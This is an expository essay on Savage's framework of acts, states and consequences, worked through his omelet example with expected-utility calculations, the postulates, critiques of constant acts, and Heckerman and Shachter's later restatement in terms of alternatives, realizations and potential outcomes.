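# Acts, States and Consequences: Savage's Framework and Its Renaming as Alternatives and Realizations

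## Savage's omelet: a decision in three parts

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Each row is something the person could do, each column is a way the world might be, and each cell is what happens to her if she takes that action and the world is that way. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that such tables became standard after Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage called the rows acts, the columns states of the world and the entries consequences, and he thought the scheme general enough for any decision.

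Leonard Jimmie Savage (1917–1971) was an American mathematician who came to statistics fairly late. He wrote his doctoral thesis on geometry and spent 1941–42 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor, John von Neumann noticed him there and thought that he was highly gifted and that his true interests lay outside pure mathematics. Savage became interested in statistics in 1944, when he joined a wartime research group at Columbia University.

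The first half of his book, which contains the theory of decision, has held up much better than the second. The second half was supposed to justify the standard statistical methods of the day, but Savage admits in the preface to the 1972 edition that it mostly fails to. Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, credits the book with making Bayesian decision theory respectable. "Bayesian" here means, roughly, that the person puts probabilities on whatever she is unsure of. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report its reputation as "the crowning glory of decision theory".

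The question behind that first half is how a person should choose when she does not know what the world is like. Ordinary logic gives her little help. If she knows that an egg is rotten, and that one rotten egg ruins an omelet, she can deduce that this egg would ruin this omelet. If she doesn't know whether the egg is rotten, she can deduce only that it either is or isn't. Savage wanted further principles, as easy to accept as those of logic, that would let her choose in such cases. Others had tried to extend logic by asking how strongly one proposition supports another, but he found that roundabout because she ultimately wants a way to decide what to do. He granted that real people often depart from his principles, which he wanted mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency".

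### The sixth egg

Savage introduced his terms with an example about an omelet. A husband volunteers to finish making it after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, still unbroken, must go into this omelet or be wasted, and he can't tell from the outside whether it is good. Savage allows him three acts. He can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away without inspecting it.

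| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet; five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet; saucer to wash | five-egg omelet; saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet; one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Jeffrey mistakenly calls the omelet the only example in the book. A few pages later, Savage describes a businessman considering whether to buy a property before an election. But the omelet is the example later writers keep returning to.

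Savage's terms fit the table closely. The *world* is the object the person is concerned about, here a single egg. A *state* of the world is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. The egg's weight and shell color don't matter to breakfast, so two states, good and rotten, are enough. The *true state* is the state the world is actually in, whether or not anybody knows it.

An *event* is a set of states, and it obtains when the true state is in that set. With one egg there is hardly any difference between events and states, so Savage also considers a dozen eggs, any of which might be rotten. That world has 2^12 = 4,096 states. The event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve of them, one for each egg. The event "at least one egg is rotten" contains every state except the one in which all the eggs are good.

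A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. The six in the omelet table all concern eggs and washing up, but Savage allows consequences of any kind, and his own list includes money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. An *act* is what the person chooses, and formally it is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so once the cook has chosen a row of the table, he can be uncertain about his breakfast only because he is uncertain about the egg.

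### Probability and utility

The cook cannot decide from the table alone. He would break the egg into the bowl if he knew it was good, and throw it away if he knew it was rotten. He doesn't know which it is, so he needs to weigh how likely each state is and how much he cares about each consequence.

The first of these is a matter of *probability*, a number between 0 and 1 for each event, with the probabilities of all the states adding up to 1. Savage meant by it a particular person's confidence, which he thought we could find by watching what she does. Most statisticians in 1954 kept the word for things that repeat, such as tosses of a coin, and saw no useful probability that this one egg is good. Suppose she has two eggs, one brown and one white. We offer her a dollar if she names one and it proves to be good, and we promise to swap both eggs for guaranteed good ones whatever happens, so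 that she has no stake in the eggs themselves. If she names the brown egg, then for her it is more probably good than the white one. Somebody else with the same evidence might reasonably name the white one.

Bets of this kind only rank events, but a coin that the person firmly believes is fair can be used to turn the ranking into numbers. If she would rather bet on the brown egg than on heads, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on the egg, her probability for the egg lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Comparing the egg with longer runs of tosses narrows that range further.

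*Utility* is a number for how much the person wants a consequence, and it too is derived from her preferences. Suppose the best consequence in the omelet table, the plain six-egg omelet, has a utility of 10, and the worst, no omelet at all, has a utility of 0. A utility of 8 for a five-egg omelet then means that the cook is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the six-egg omelet and a 20% chance of no omelet, which can be tested. The choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any preference among acts.

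The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Thoma illustrates it with somebody deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. She thinks there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy, and assigns the year a utility of 200 if it is and 20 if it isn't. The expected utility of going is half of 200 plus half of 20, or 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way, so she goes. Long before Savage, in 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should value a gamble by the average utility of its winnings instead of the average winnings, as Zappia (2026) recounts in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*. Savage set out conditions on preferences and proved that anyone who meets them has probabilities and utilities of this sort and prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

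### What the cook should do

Savage's table has no numbers. To illustrate the calculation, suppose the cook has the following utilities. Let p be his probability that the egg is good, so 1 − p is his probability that it is rotten.

| Act | Good (p) | Rotten (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 7 + 2p |
| Throw away | 6 | 8 | 8 − 2p |

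With these numbers, having to wash a saucer lowers the value of an outcome by 1 unit in either state. Wasting a good egg lowers it by 2, since the same five-egg omelet is worth 8 when the discarded egg was rotten and 6 when it was good. The last column is found by multiplying out, so for the saucer 9p + 7(1 − p) becomes 7 + 2p.

At an even chance the bowl scores 5, the saucer 8 and throwing away 7, so he reaches for the saucer. To find where his choice changes, set the scores equal in pairs. Throwing away and the saucer tie when 8 − 2p = 7 + 2p, which is at p = 1/4. The saucer and the bowl tie when 7 + 2p = 10p, at p = 7/8. So he should throw the egg away if p is below 1/4, use the saucer if it is between 1/4 and 7/8, and break the egg into the bowl if it is above 7/8. (The bowl and throwing away also tie, at p = 2/3, but by then the saucer is well ahead of both.)

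The cut-offs are easier to understand as odds. Compared with the saucer, the bowl gains him 1 unit if the egg is good, because there is no saucer to wash, and loses him 7 if it is rotten. He should therefore use the bowl only if he thinks the egg is more than seven times as likely to be good as rotten. Compared with throwing the egg away, the saucer gains him 3 units if the egg is good and loses him 1 if it is rotten, so it is worth using if he thinks the egg is more than a third as likely to be good as rotten.

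The saucer is not the best act in either column, so a cook who knew the state of the egg would never use it. Yet it is the right choice over five-eighths of the range of p. It works like insurance, because the cook accepts a small, certain loss, the washing-up, to avoid the risk of a larger one. If washing up subtracts c units instead of 1, the saucer is best between p = c/4 and p = 1 − c/8. This interval shrinks as c grows and vanishes at c = 8/3. If c is larger than that, the cook should never inspect the egg, but should use the bowl if p is above 2/3 and throw the egg away if it is below.

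Teachers still put numbers like these on the story. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* omits the option of throwing the egg away and sets the probability of a good egg at 0.8. With that probability and the utilities above, the cook would use the saucer, which has an expected utility of 8.6, compared with 8 for the bowl.

Instead of maximizing expected utility, the cook could apply the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which needs no probabilities for the states. For each act and state, he works out the loss, meaning how far the act falls short of the best he could have done in that state. He then chooses the act whose largest loss is smallest. The bowl loses nothing if the egg is good and 8 if it is rotten; the saucer loses 1 either way; throwing away loses 4 if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. The largest losses are therefore 8, 1 and 4, so under this rule the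 cook should use the saucer, even if he is 99 percent sure that the egg is good and the bowl has an expected utility of 9.9 against the saucer's 8.98. Anyone who thinks the cook's confidence should affect his choice will find that hard to accept, and by 1971 Savage was listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had grown up with.

### Savage's debts

Savage's closest forerunner was the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote *Truth and probability* (1931) in 1926; it was published after his death. Ramsey measured a person's beliefs by how she is willing to act and bet. Savage considered Ramsey's concepts of probability and utility essentially the same as his own, though he mainly credited the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti for the view of probability. The modern treatment of utility came from von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in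 their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They took probabilities as given and proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions chooses as if to maximize expected utility. Savage describes part of his own account as "virtually copied" from theirs. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, see Savage as joining two strands, one that derived probability from an assumed utility (in the form of money) and another that derived utility from assumed probabilities. This account fits de Finetti better than Ramsey, who had already defined probability and utility together. The three-part description itself came from Wald. Savage writes that his notions of states, acts and consequences "were in fact derived" from the minimax theory. That theory put no probabilities on the states, and a person can use the description without accepting expected utility.

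Savage's table has lasted better than his terminology. Decision analysts, who apply the theory to practical choices, now usually say "alternative" instead of "act". *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) retells the omelet story with that word and also replaces "consequence" with "realization", which does not suggest that anyone need care about what it names. Both new terms mean exactly what Savage's did.

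## Acts as functions from states to consequences

Savage defined an act as a function from S, the set of states, to F, the set of consequences. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is the function f with f(good) = six-egg omelet and f(rotten) = no omelet and five good eggs wasted. He defined acts this way because he saw no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequence in every state. For example, the omelet table has one row for breaking the egg into the bowl, whether the cook uses his left hand or his right, because the choice of hand makes no difference to his breakfast in either state. If the cook had a sore wrist and cared which hand he used, the consequences would differ and these would be two separate acts.

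This definition doesn't include how the cook moves his hands or whether he could perform the act at all. Critics have emphasized the second omission.

### Choosing a policy

One decision often leads to another. If a rotten egg ruins the omelet, the cook has to find something else for breakfast and appease his wife, but the table omits these later choices. Savage's answer was to split "break into bowl" into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and another in which the family goes to a restaurant. Each of these policies still assigns one consequence to each state, so each is a function, and the chain of decisions becomes a single choice among policies.

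Breaking the egg into the saucer is already a policy of this kind. The cook looks at the egg, then either adds it to the bowl or throws it out. Since the egg may be good or rotten, and he can respond to each in two ways, he has four saucer policies. The table shows only the sensible one, which is to add a good egg and throw out a rotten one. Always adding the egg has the same result as breaking it straight into the bowl, except that he also has a saucer to wash. Always throwing it out has the same result as discarding it unseen, again with a saucer to wash. The fourth policy is to add a rotten egg and throw out a good one.

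This view of decisions came partly from statistics. According to Savage, most experimenters of the day thought of statistics as a way to draw conclusions from data they had already gathered. Statisticians thought it short-sighted to gather data without planning the analysis, and wanted experimenters to plan both together.

Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposite approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and he granted that there is some truth in both. Taken to its limit, looking before you leap means choosing now a single policy for the rest of your life, with every detail settled for every state the world might be in. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because, he thought, nobody could come close to making such a plan, not because the person might later regret it. People can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess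 that way.

Savage still kept the "look before you leap" principle. On his account, someone who crosses her bridges as she comes to them is isolating a problem small enough (a "small world") for her to apply the principle within it. Acts therefore have no dates, because the person makes a single decision that covers whatever she may learn later.

### What the person has to rank

The cook has three available acts, but there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible functions from states to consequences, since each of the two states can be assigned any of the six consequences.

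Each of the six consequences appears only once in the omelet table, three of them under "good" and three under "rotten". Nine of the 36 functions therefore give each state a consequence from its own column. Three of these nine are the available acts, and the other six are new combinations. One of the new combinations gives a plain six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a plain five-egg omelet if it is rotten, which the cook could manage only if he knew the egg's state before breaking it. The remaining 27 functions put at least one consequence in a state where it cannot happen. They include all six constant acts, which have the same consequence in both states, such as a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten.

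The number of functions grows quickly with the number of states. If the cook were unsure about a dozen eggs, there would be 4,096 states, and with the same six consequences the number of functions would have 3,188 digits.

Savage's theory concerns a person who has a preference, or is indifferent, between any two of these acts. Savage never lists this as a postulate. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, noticed that the proofs need constant acts, which the seven postulates don't supply unless "acts" means all functions from states to consequences. *Great Expectations. Part I* reads Savage as meaning all such functions, on the ground that we can question a person about any pair of them, and calls this "a rather strong assumption".

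It is hard to elicit a person's preferences among several acts. Suppose we offer a hot man a swim, a shower or a glass of beer, and he takes the swim. We still don't know whether he prefers the shower to the beer, and if we now offer him those two, he is choosing between a shower after a swim and a beer after a swim. Savage reports a way round this that he learned from the statistician W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, we draw two at random, and he gets whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them honestly, but the method works only for acts that the experimenter can provide.

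### From preferences to probabilities

The theorem starts only from preferences between acts. Savage sets seven conditions on these preferences, which he calls postulates P1 to P7.

P1 requires a person's preferences among acts to form a ranking. For any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she prefers neither f to g nor g to h, she doesn't prefer f to h. Savage defended this by introspection. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he found that his beliefs contradicted one another, and he never had trouble reversing one of the three preferences. He considered letting some acts be incomparable, but guessed that this would be unproductive.

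P2 comes from what he called the sure-thing principle. His businessman would buy the property if he knew that the Republican was going to win the election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy it without knowing. "Knowing" has no definition in terms of preferences, so Savage needed a version without it. Suppose two acts have the same consequences outside some event. Under P2, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. Pawitan and Lee illustrate the postulate with bets on a race between three horses:

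| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If C wins, f and g have the same consequence, and so do f′ and g′. Each choice therefore depends only on the consequences if A or B wins. Those are the same in both choices, so anyone who prefers g to f should prefer g′ to f′.

With P2 in place, Savage could define preferring g to f "given B" without mentioning knowledge. A person prefers g to f given B if she prefers g to f after both acts are modified outside B so that they agree there. This fits Savage's view that a person who will find out whether B obtains, and then choose between f and g, is already choosing among four policies, since she can plan on either act if B obtains and on either act if it doesn't. If she prefers g given B, then under her best policy she chooses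 g if B obtains. An event is *null* if she is indifferent between all acts given that event, which in effect means that she treats it as impossible.

P2 is also where many people part company with the theory. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that Pawitan and Lee set out as a lottery with 100 tickets, each equally likely to win:

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
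|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| IV | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Most people prefer I, which makes them rich for certain, to II, and prefer IV to III. The last column is the same within each pair, so P2 rules out this combination. Savage at first had the same preferences, then switched to III over IV and wrote that he had "corrected an error". As Pawitan and Lee observe, P2 gave him no reason to change that preference rather than the one for I over II, since it rules out only the combination.

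So far the person has ranked only acts, but constant acts let her rank consequences too. She prefers one consequence to another if she prefers having it in every state to having the other in every state. P3 requires this ranking to stay the same given any event that isn't null. Learning that the egg is rotten may change which act the cook chooses, but not whether he prefers a six-egg omelet to a five-egg one. Each consequence must therefore be described fully enough that its value doesn't vary with the state. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates, which generations of researchers had missed. His note misstated P5 and P6, but Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected the wording and pointed out that the proof uses neither.

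P4 ensures that bets like the one on the two eggs show which event she thinks more probable. Such a bet is an act with a better consequence if the event obtains and a worse one if it doesn't. P4 requires that changing the stakes never change which event she bets on. If she would bet a dollar on the brown egg, she should bet a penny on it too. Savage conceded that people may think harder when there is more to win, but he chose to pretend that thinking takes no effort. He suspected that treating thinking as another act to decide on would lead to an endless regress.

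P5 is the condition that she prefers some consequence to some other. Without it there would be no prizes to bet with.

The first five postulates yield a ranking of events that already resembles probability. No event is less probable than the impossible one. If neither B nor C can occur together with D, then B is more probable than C exactly when "B or D" is more probable than "C or D". This follows from P2, because bets on "B or D" and "C or D" pay the same prize if D occurs.

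P6 makes it possible to turn this ranking into numbers. If she prefers h to g, then for any consequence, however good or bad, she must be able to divide the states into a finite number of events, each so improbable that substituting this consequence in either act, throughout any one event, leaves her preference unchanged. Savage suggests that she choose a coin and toss it so many times that attaching the consequence to any one sequence of heads and tails wouldn't change her preference. It follows that no consequence is infinitely good or bad. Savage pointed out that nobody who would risk being killed crossing the street to greet a friend can think death is infinitely bad, though people sometimes talk as if it were.

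P6 can't hold with a finite number of states. Suppose it did, and let s be the least probable state that isn't null. The person would rather bet on s than on an impossible event, so P6 requires that she can divide the states into events that are each less probable than s. But at least one of these events must contain a state that isn't null, which makes the event at least as probable as s. In the omelet example, the two states can only be divided into "good" and "rotten", and neither is less probable than "rotten". To satisfy P6, the cook's states would have to describe an endless series of coin tosses as well as the egg.

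Savage derives numerical probabilities from such a set of states by dividing it into n parts that the person finds nearly equal in probability, meaning that she never finds the union of any r parts more probable than the union of any r + 1. To measure an event B, let k be the largest number of parts whose union, for some choice of parts, she doesn't find more probable than B. The probability of B then lies between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. With 1,000 parts and k = 640, for instance, it is between 0.639 and 0.642. As n grows, k/n converges to a single number. Savage proved that these numbers behave as probabilities should and are the only probabilities that match her ranking of events.

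Suppes doubted that P6 had much to do with being rational. He separated "rationality axioms", which any reflective person should satisfy, from "structure axioms", which restrict the situations a theory applies to, and he put P5 and P6 among the latter. He describes a bread distributor who must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves for a day that may be rainy or dry. Suppes's own theory has a structure axiom that requires infinitely many acts. Since the distributor has too few, Suppes would say that the theory doesn't apply to him, not that he is irrational. Suppes also found it misleading to include coin tosses in the states when the coin has no effect on the rain. This seems right, though it is more an objection to P6 as a test of the cook's good sense than to P6 as a device for measuring his beliefs, since he can always imagine a coin.

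### From probabilities to utilities

Savage calls an act a *gamble* if it has only a finite number of possible consequences, leaving aside events of probability zero. He shows that the person is indifferent between any two gambles that offer the same consequences with the same probabilities, even if the probabilities come from different events. For example, she values a 50% chance of a six-egg omelet the same whether it depends on a coin toss or a horse race.

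Savage could now use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which gave the cook's utility of 8 for a five-egg omelet. The postulates guarantee that for any consequence between the best and the worst, there is exactly one gamble on those two that the person finds just as good. The chance of the best consequence in that gamble can serve as the utility, so the cook's earlier numbers are divided by ten.

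If the egg has an even chance of being good, using the saucer has two equally likely consequences, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The cook is indifferent between the first and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best consequence and a 10% chance of the worst, and between the second and a similar gamble with a 70% chance of the best. Replacing the two consequences with these gambles turns the saucer into a single gamble with a chance of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8 of the best consequence and 0.2 of the worst. In the same way, the bowl gives a chance of 0.5 of the best consequence, and throwing the egg away gives 0.7. Each act's chance of the best consequence is its expected utility. The cook wants the largest such chance, so he uses the saucer.

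P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. If a person finds every possible consequence of g at least as good as act f as a whole, she must find g at least as good as f. The same holds with "at least as bad". Savage constructed preferences that satisfy P1 to P6 but violate P7, so P7 does not follow from the other postulates. With P7 added, the postulates also imply that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad any consequence can be. Savage overlooked this in 1954, and reported in a footnote to the 1972 edition that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had since discovered it.

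The theorem is that if a person's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events, and a bounded utility for consequences that is unique except for its zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. For any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage knew of no argument that consistency requires the same for infinite sequences of events, so he did not assume it.

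The theorem does not show that the agent calculates expected utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, her preferences might satisfy the postulates but have little to do with her actual beliefs and desires, although the best explanation of such preferences seems to be that they come from the beliefs and desires the theorem recovers. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, add that the cook reasons in the opposite direction from the theorem. He considers how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, and forms his preferences from that.

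### Acts that nobody could perform

To rank the consequences, the cook had to compare constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One of them wastes five good eggs and leaves him with no omelet even when the sixth egg is good and would not have spoiled the others. Another gives him a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Suppes objected to such acts within two years of the book's publication. Savage had wanted choices to reveal preferences, but Suppes could imagine no behavior that would persuade him that somebody had chosen the guaranteed six-egg omelet. Wallis's method doesn't help, because the experimenter couldn't deliver that omelet if the sixth egg were rotten.

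Gaifman and Liu stress that the cook must not only picture the miracle but take it seriously enough to rank it alongside things that might really happen. In another of their examples, a traveler goes to the airport and may find that her flight has been canceled. If the flight leaves, "arrived by plane at such a time" is a consequence of her act. The theory also requires her to value arriving by that plane when the plane never took off. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives a more dramatic example, an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result.

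Describing consequences more fully makes this problem worse. P3 gives Savage reason to use consequences such as "a refreshing swim with friends", since the value of merely owning a bathing suit depends on where the picnic is. But a more detailed consequence is compatible with fewer states. Gaifman and Liu (2015) remark in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that a constant act would now have to give a woman the pleasure of that swim while she sits on the beach with the tennis racket she bought instead of the bathing suit.

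One defense of the extra acts is that they do no harm. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) grants that a person can usually choose from only a few acts, but holds that a rational person could compare any two hypothetical acts, and that adding options needn't change her preferences among the original ones. That last point is true, but the added preferences are needed to pin down probabilities. Suppose the cook ranks the saucer first, throwing away second and the bowl last. With the utilities given earlier, this ranking fits any probability of a good egg between 1/4 and 2/3. Only his preferences among other acts could narrow that range, and if those acts make no sense to him, it is unclear what his answers would measure.

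Suppes thought the most reasonable way to interpret a preference between constant acts was as a direct judgment of their consequences. The cook, for example, simply likes six eggs better than five. Suppes kept constant acts in his own axioms on this interpretation because he could not prove his theorem without them. As a result, some preferences no longer represent choices that anyone might make. This might have bothered Savage less than Suppes supposed. Savage thought that a person checking her own decisions for consistency should ask what she would do in a given situation, without actually being put in it. Even so, it is odd to ask her what she would do if she could have a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one.

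Gaifman and Liu consider and reject a seemingly easier solution, which is to replace the omelet with money when the egg is rotten. A sum of money can be paid in any state, so this would work if the cook regarded some sum as just as good as a six-egg omelet. But it isn't clear what that equivalence means for a man who has to finish making breakfast, and much of the appeal of Savage's theory was that it could deal with consequences other than money and goods.

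Gaifman and Liu's own solution uses only two constant acts. They prove that two are enough if the person prefers one to the other and we want utilities only for gambles. For example, the better act could give a prize in every state, and the worse act nothing in every state. Savage also needed only two constant acts to derive probabilities, because bets between two consequences suffice for that. He needed the others only to derive utilities, which Gaifman and Liu obtain in another way.

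Suppose the cook's probability that the egg is good is 1/2, and an act gives him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. He finds this act exactly as good as a bet that wins the prize with probability 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by the probability of a good egg gives 0.8, the utility of a six-egg omelet when the egg is good. He never has to imagine a six-egg omelet containing a rotten egg. He can find the utility of each other consequence in the same way, in the state where it occurs. The expected utility of an act is then the sum of the utilities of its consequences, each multiplied by the probability of the event in which it occurs.

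This rules out the miraculous acts, but some strange ones remain. Gaifman and Liu keep an assumption that Savage made without stating it, that from any two acts and an event we can form a third act, which follows one of them if the event obtains and the other if it doesn't. Applied to the cook's three available acts, this produces exactly the nine functions that keep each consequence in its own column. The cook no longer has to rank the other 27, but he does have to rank the act that yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, which he could perform only if he could see through the shell. That is much less to ask, because he knows what each of these outcomes is like and lacks only the information about the egg.

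Gaifman and Liu give up a general theory of acts with infinitely many consequences. They argue that nobody needs one, because a theory of human decisions should deal with choices among a finite number of options with a finite number of consequences. Their theory still needs infinitely many states because it keeps P6. But they show that a countable collection of events is enough, whereas Savage's proof required a far larger one. Other theories, including Jeffrey's, avoid constant acts by changing the framework.

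### Acts without a definition

The impossible acts arise because Savage defines an act as any function from states to consequences. In a footnote to *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter quote this definition but say that they instead take the act as a primitive, an idea they use without defining it. They add that many decision analysts do the same, and cite Ronald Howard as an example. They also treat consequences and states as primitives, along with the rule that the act and the state together determine the consequence.

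On this view, throwing the egg away is something the cook can do, and the associated function describes what would result in each state. The list of acts can then be limited to the three the cook has available. It includes a constant act only if the person really has one available, so nobody has to evaluate an act that yields a good omelet even when the egg is rotten. The acts can also be specified before the states and consequences, whereas Savage's definition requires the states and consequences first. People usually know their options before they have worked out what those options depend on.

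Acts with the same consequences can also remain distinct. Breaking the egg with the left hand and breaking it with the right are two acts, even if their rows in the table are identical. If the cook later remembers his sore wrist, he only has to change the entries. The disadvantage is that there is no longer a rule for when two acts are the same, so the analyst has to judge which differences need separate rows.

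The larger loss is the representation theorem. A ranking of three acts is too little to determine a probability and a utility, as the range from 1/4 to 2/3 showed, and it doesn't prove that the cook should maximize expected utility. An analyst who starts from the available acts has to get the probability and utility another way, for example by asking about bets on coins and prizes. These bets are also hypothetical acts, but the analyst can choose ones that make sense. Heckerman and Shachter didn't need the theorem because they wanted to define cause. For that they needed to know what each act would lead to in each state and which states the person thinks possible, but not how much she wants any of the results.

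## How the states of the world are drawn up

The omelet table assumes that one rotten egg ruins an omelet. A cook who wasn't sure of that couldn't fill in the cell for breaking a rotten egg into the bowl, so for him that act would not yet be a function from states to consequences. Savage anticipated this objection. A state should leave out nothing relevant, so this cook's states must also specify whether one rotten egg ruins an omelet, which Savage called the culinary question. The egg has two possible conditions and the question has two possible answers, which makes four states.

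| Act | Good; a rotten egg would spoil an omelet | Good; a rotten egg would not | Rotten, and spoils the omelet | Rotten, but does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | six-egg omelet | no omelet; five good eggs wasted | six-egg omelet |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet; saucer to wash | six-egg omelet; saucer to wash | five-egg omelet; saucer to wash | five-egg omelet; saucer to wash |
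| Throw away | five-egg omelet; one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet; one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet | five-egg omelet |

The repair can change what the cook should do. Let q be his probability that a rotten egg would spoil the omelet, which is in effect 1 in the original table. If he doesn't mind a rotten egg that he can't taste, then with the utilities used earlier and an even chance that the egg is good, the bowl now has an expected utility of 10 − 5q, against 8 for the saucer. He should therefore use the bowl if q is below 0.4.

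Savage thought it obvious that any doubt about what an act would lead to can be treated as doubt about the state, so that each act has one consequence in each state, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. Ignorance of mathematics is harder to treat this way. Savage lists the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, but she could work out any digit by logic alone, so a state in which that digit was different would be a contradiction. He accepted that his idealized person cannot be uncertain about mathematical statements that logic can settle.

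### Building states from acts and consequences

The first two columns of the enlarged table are identical, because if the egg is good, it doesn't matter what a rotten one would have done. The cook therefore needs only three states. He could have found them by asking which distinct columns the table might have, without thinking about rot or cooking.

Heckerman and Shachter use this reverse procedure for decisions in which no states come readily to mind. Their example is a smoker deciding whether to quit. The model has only two consequences, getting lung cancer and not getting it.

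| State | Cancer if she continues? | Cancer if she quits? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes |

These states have no familiar names, so they are numbered. In state 1, she gets cancer if she smokes but not if she quits. In states 2 and 3, her choice has no effect on whether she gets cancer. In state 4, she gets cancer only if she quits. That sounds far-fetched, and she may give it a probability of zero.

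A state of this kind lists the consequence each act would have. If there are a acts and each could have any of c consequences, there are at most c^a states. In the smoking example, two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4. Adding a third act, cutting down to a few cigarettes a day, would give 2³ = 8.

Smokers may differ in much finer ways. Heckerman and Shachter mention the susceptibility of lung tissue to tar, which could take infinitely many values. But two values can share a state if they lead to the same result whether a smoker continues or quits. This gives "relevant" in Savage's definition a precise meaning: a difference between two descriptions of the world is relevant if some available act would have different consequences under them.

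Three acts and six consequences give 6³ = 216 functions from acts to consequences. This count is like the earlier one of 36 functions from states to consequences, but Savage's table has only two states.

Nearly all of the 216 are absurd. In 208 of them, some act has a consequence that it never has in Savage's table, such as a saucer to wash after the cook has thrown the egg away unseen. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In four of these, the egg is good if he breaks it into the saucer and rotten if he throws it away, or the reverse. These can be ruled out because the egg's condition doesn't depend on what he does with it. Two of the other four are Savage's original states, good and rotten. Another is the state that Savage's repair added, in which the egg is rotten but doesn't spoil the omelet. In the last one, the egg is good but breaking it into the bowl would still leave him without an omelet,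 perhaps because he would knock the bowl over. Neither version of the table includes that possibility, and whether it should depends on how clumsy the cook thinks he is. The formula gives only an upper limit, and reducing 216 states to two or three takes knowledge of the situation.

### States that nobody can observe

The cook can find out which state he is in by breaking the egg. The smoker cannot find out hers, because two of the four states remain possible whatever she does. If she quits and stays healthy, the state may be 1 or 2, and if she continues and gets cancer, it may be 1 or 3. In general, observing the consequence of one act fills in one entry of the list and leaves c^(a−1) states possible. Heckerman and Shachter call a statement about the true state in such a case a *counterfactual*, meaning that no observation can verify it. They maintain in their conference paper that the states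 are still well defined.

They trace the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 worked out how to estimate the difference in yield between crops on the same plot when only one had been planted there. The statistician Donald Rubin formalized it in 1978, and the decision analyst Ronald Howard in 1990. Statisticians now call the entries *potential outcomes*. A patient has one potential outcome under a new drug and another under the standard treatment, and we see only the one for the treatment he gets.

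Heckerman and Shachter represent the whole list with a single *mapping variable*. Let s be the decision whether to smoke and l be whether the person gets lung cancer. The mapping variable l(s) has four possible values, one for each row of the smoking table, and each value is a rule that assigns a result to each choice. Together, s and l(s) determine l. Savage's state of the world is then the mapping variable for all the consequences as a function of all the decisions. In larger problems, an analyst can split this variable into several smaller ones, as Heckerman and Shachter do for a patient's response to a doctor's recommendation.

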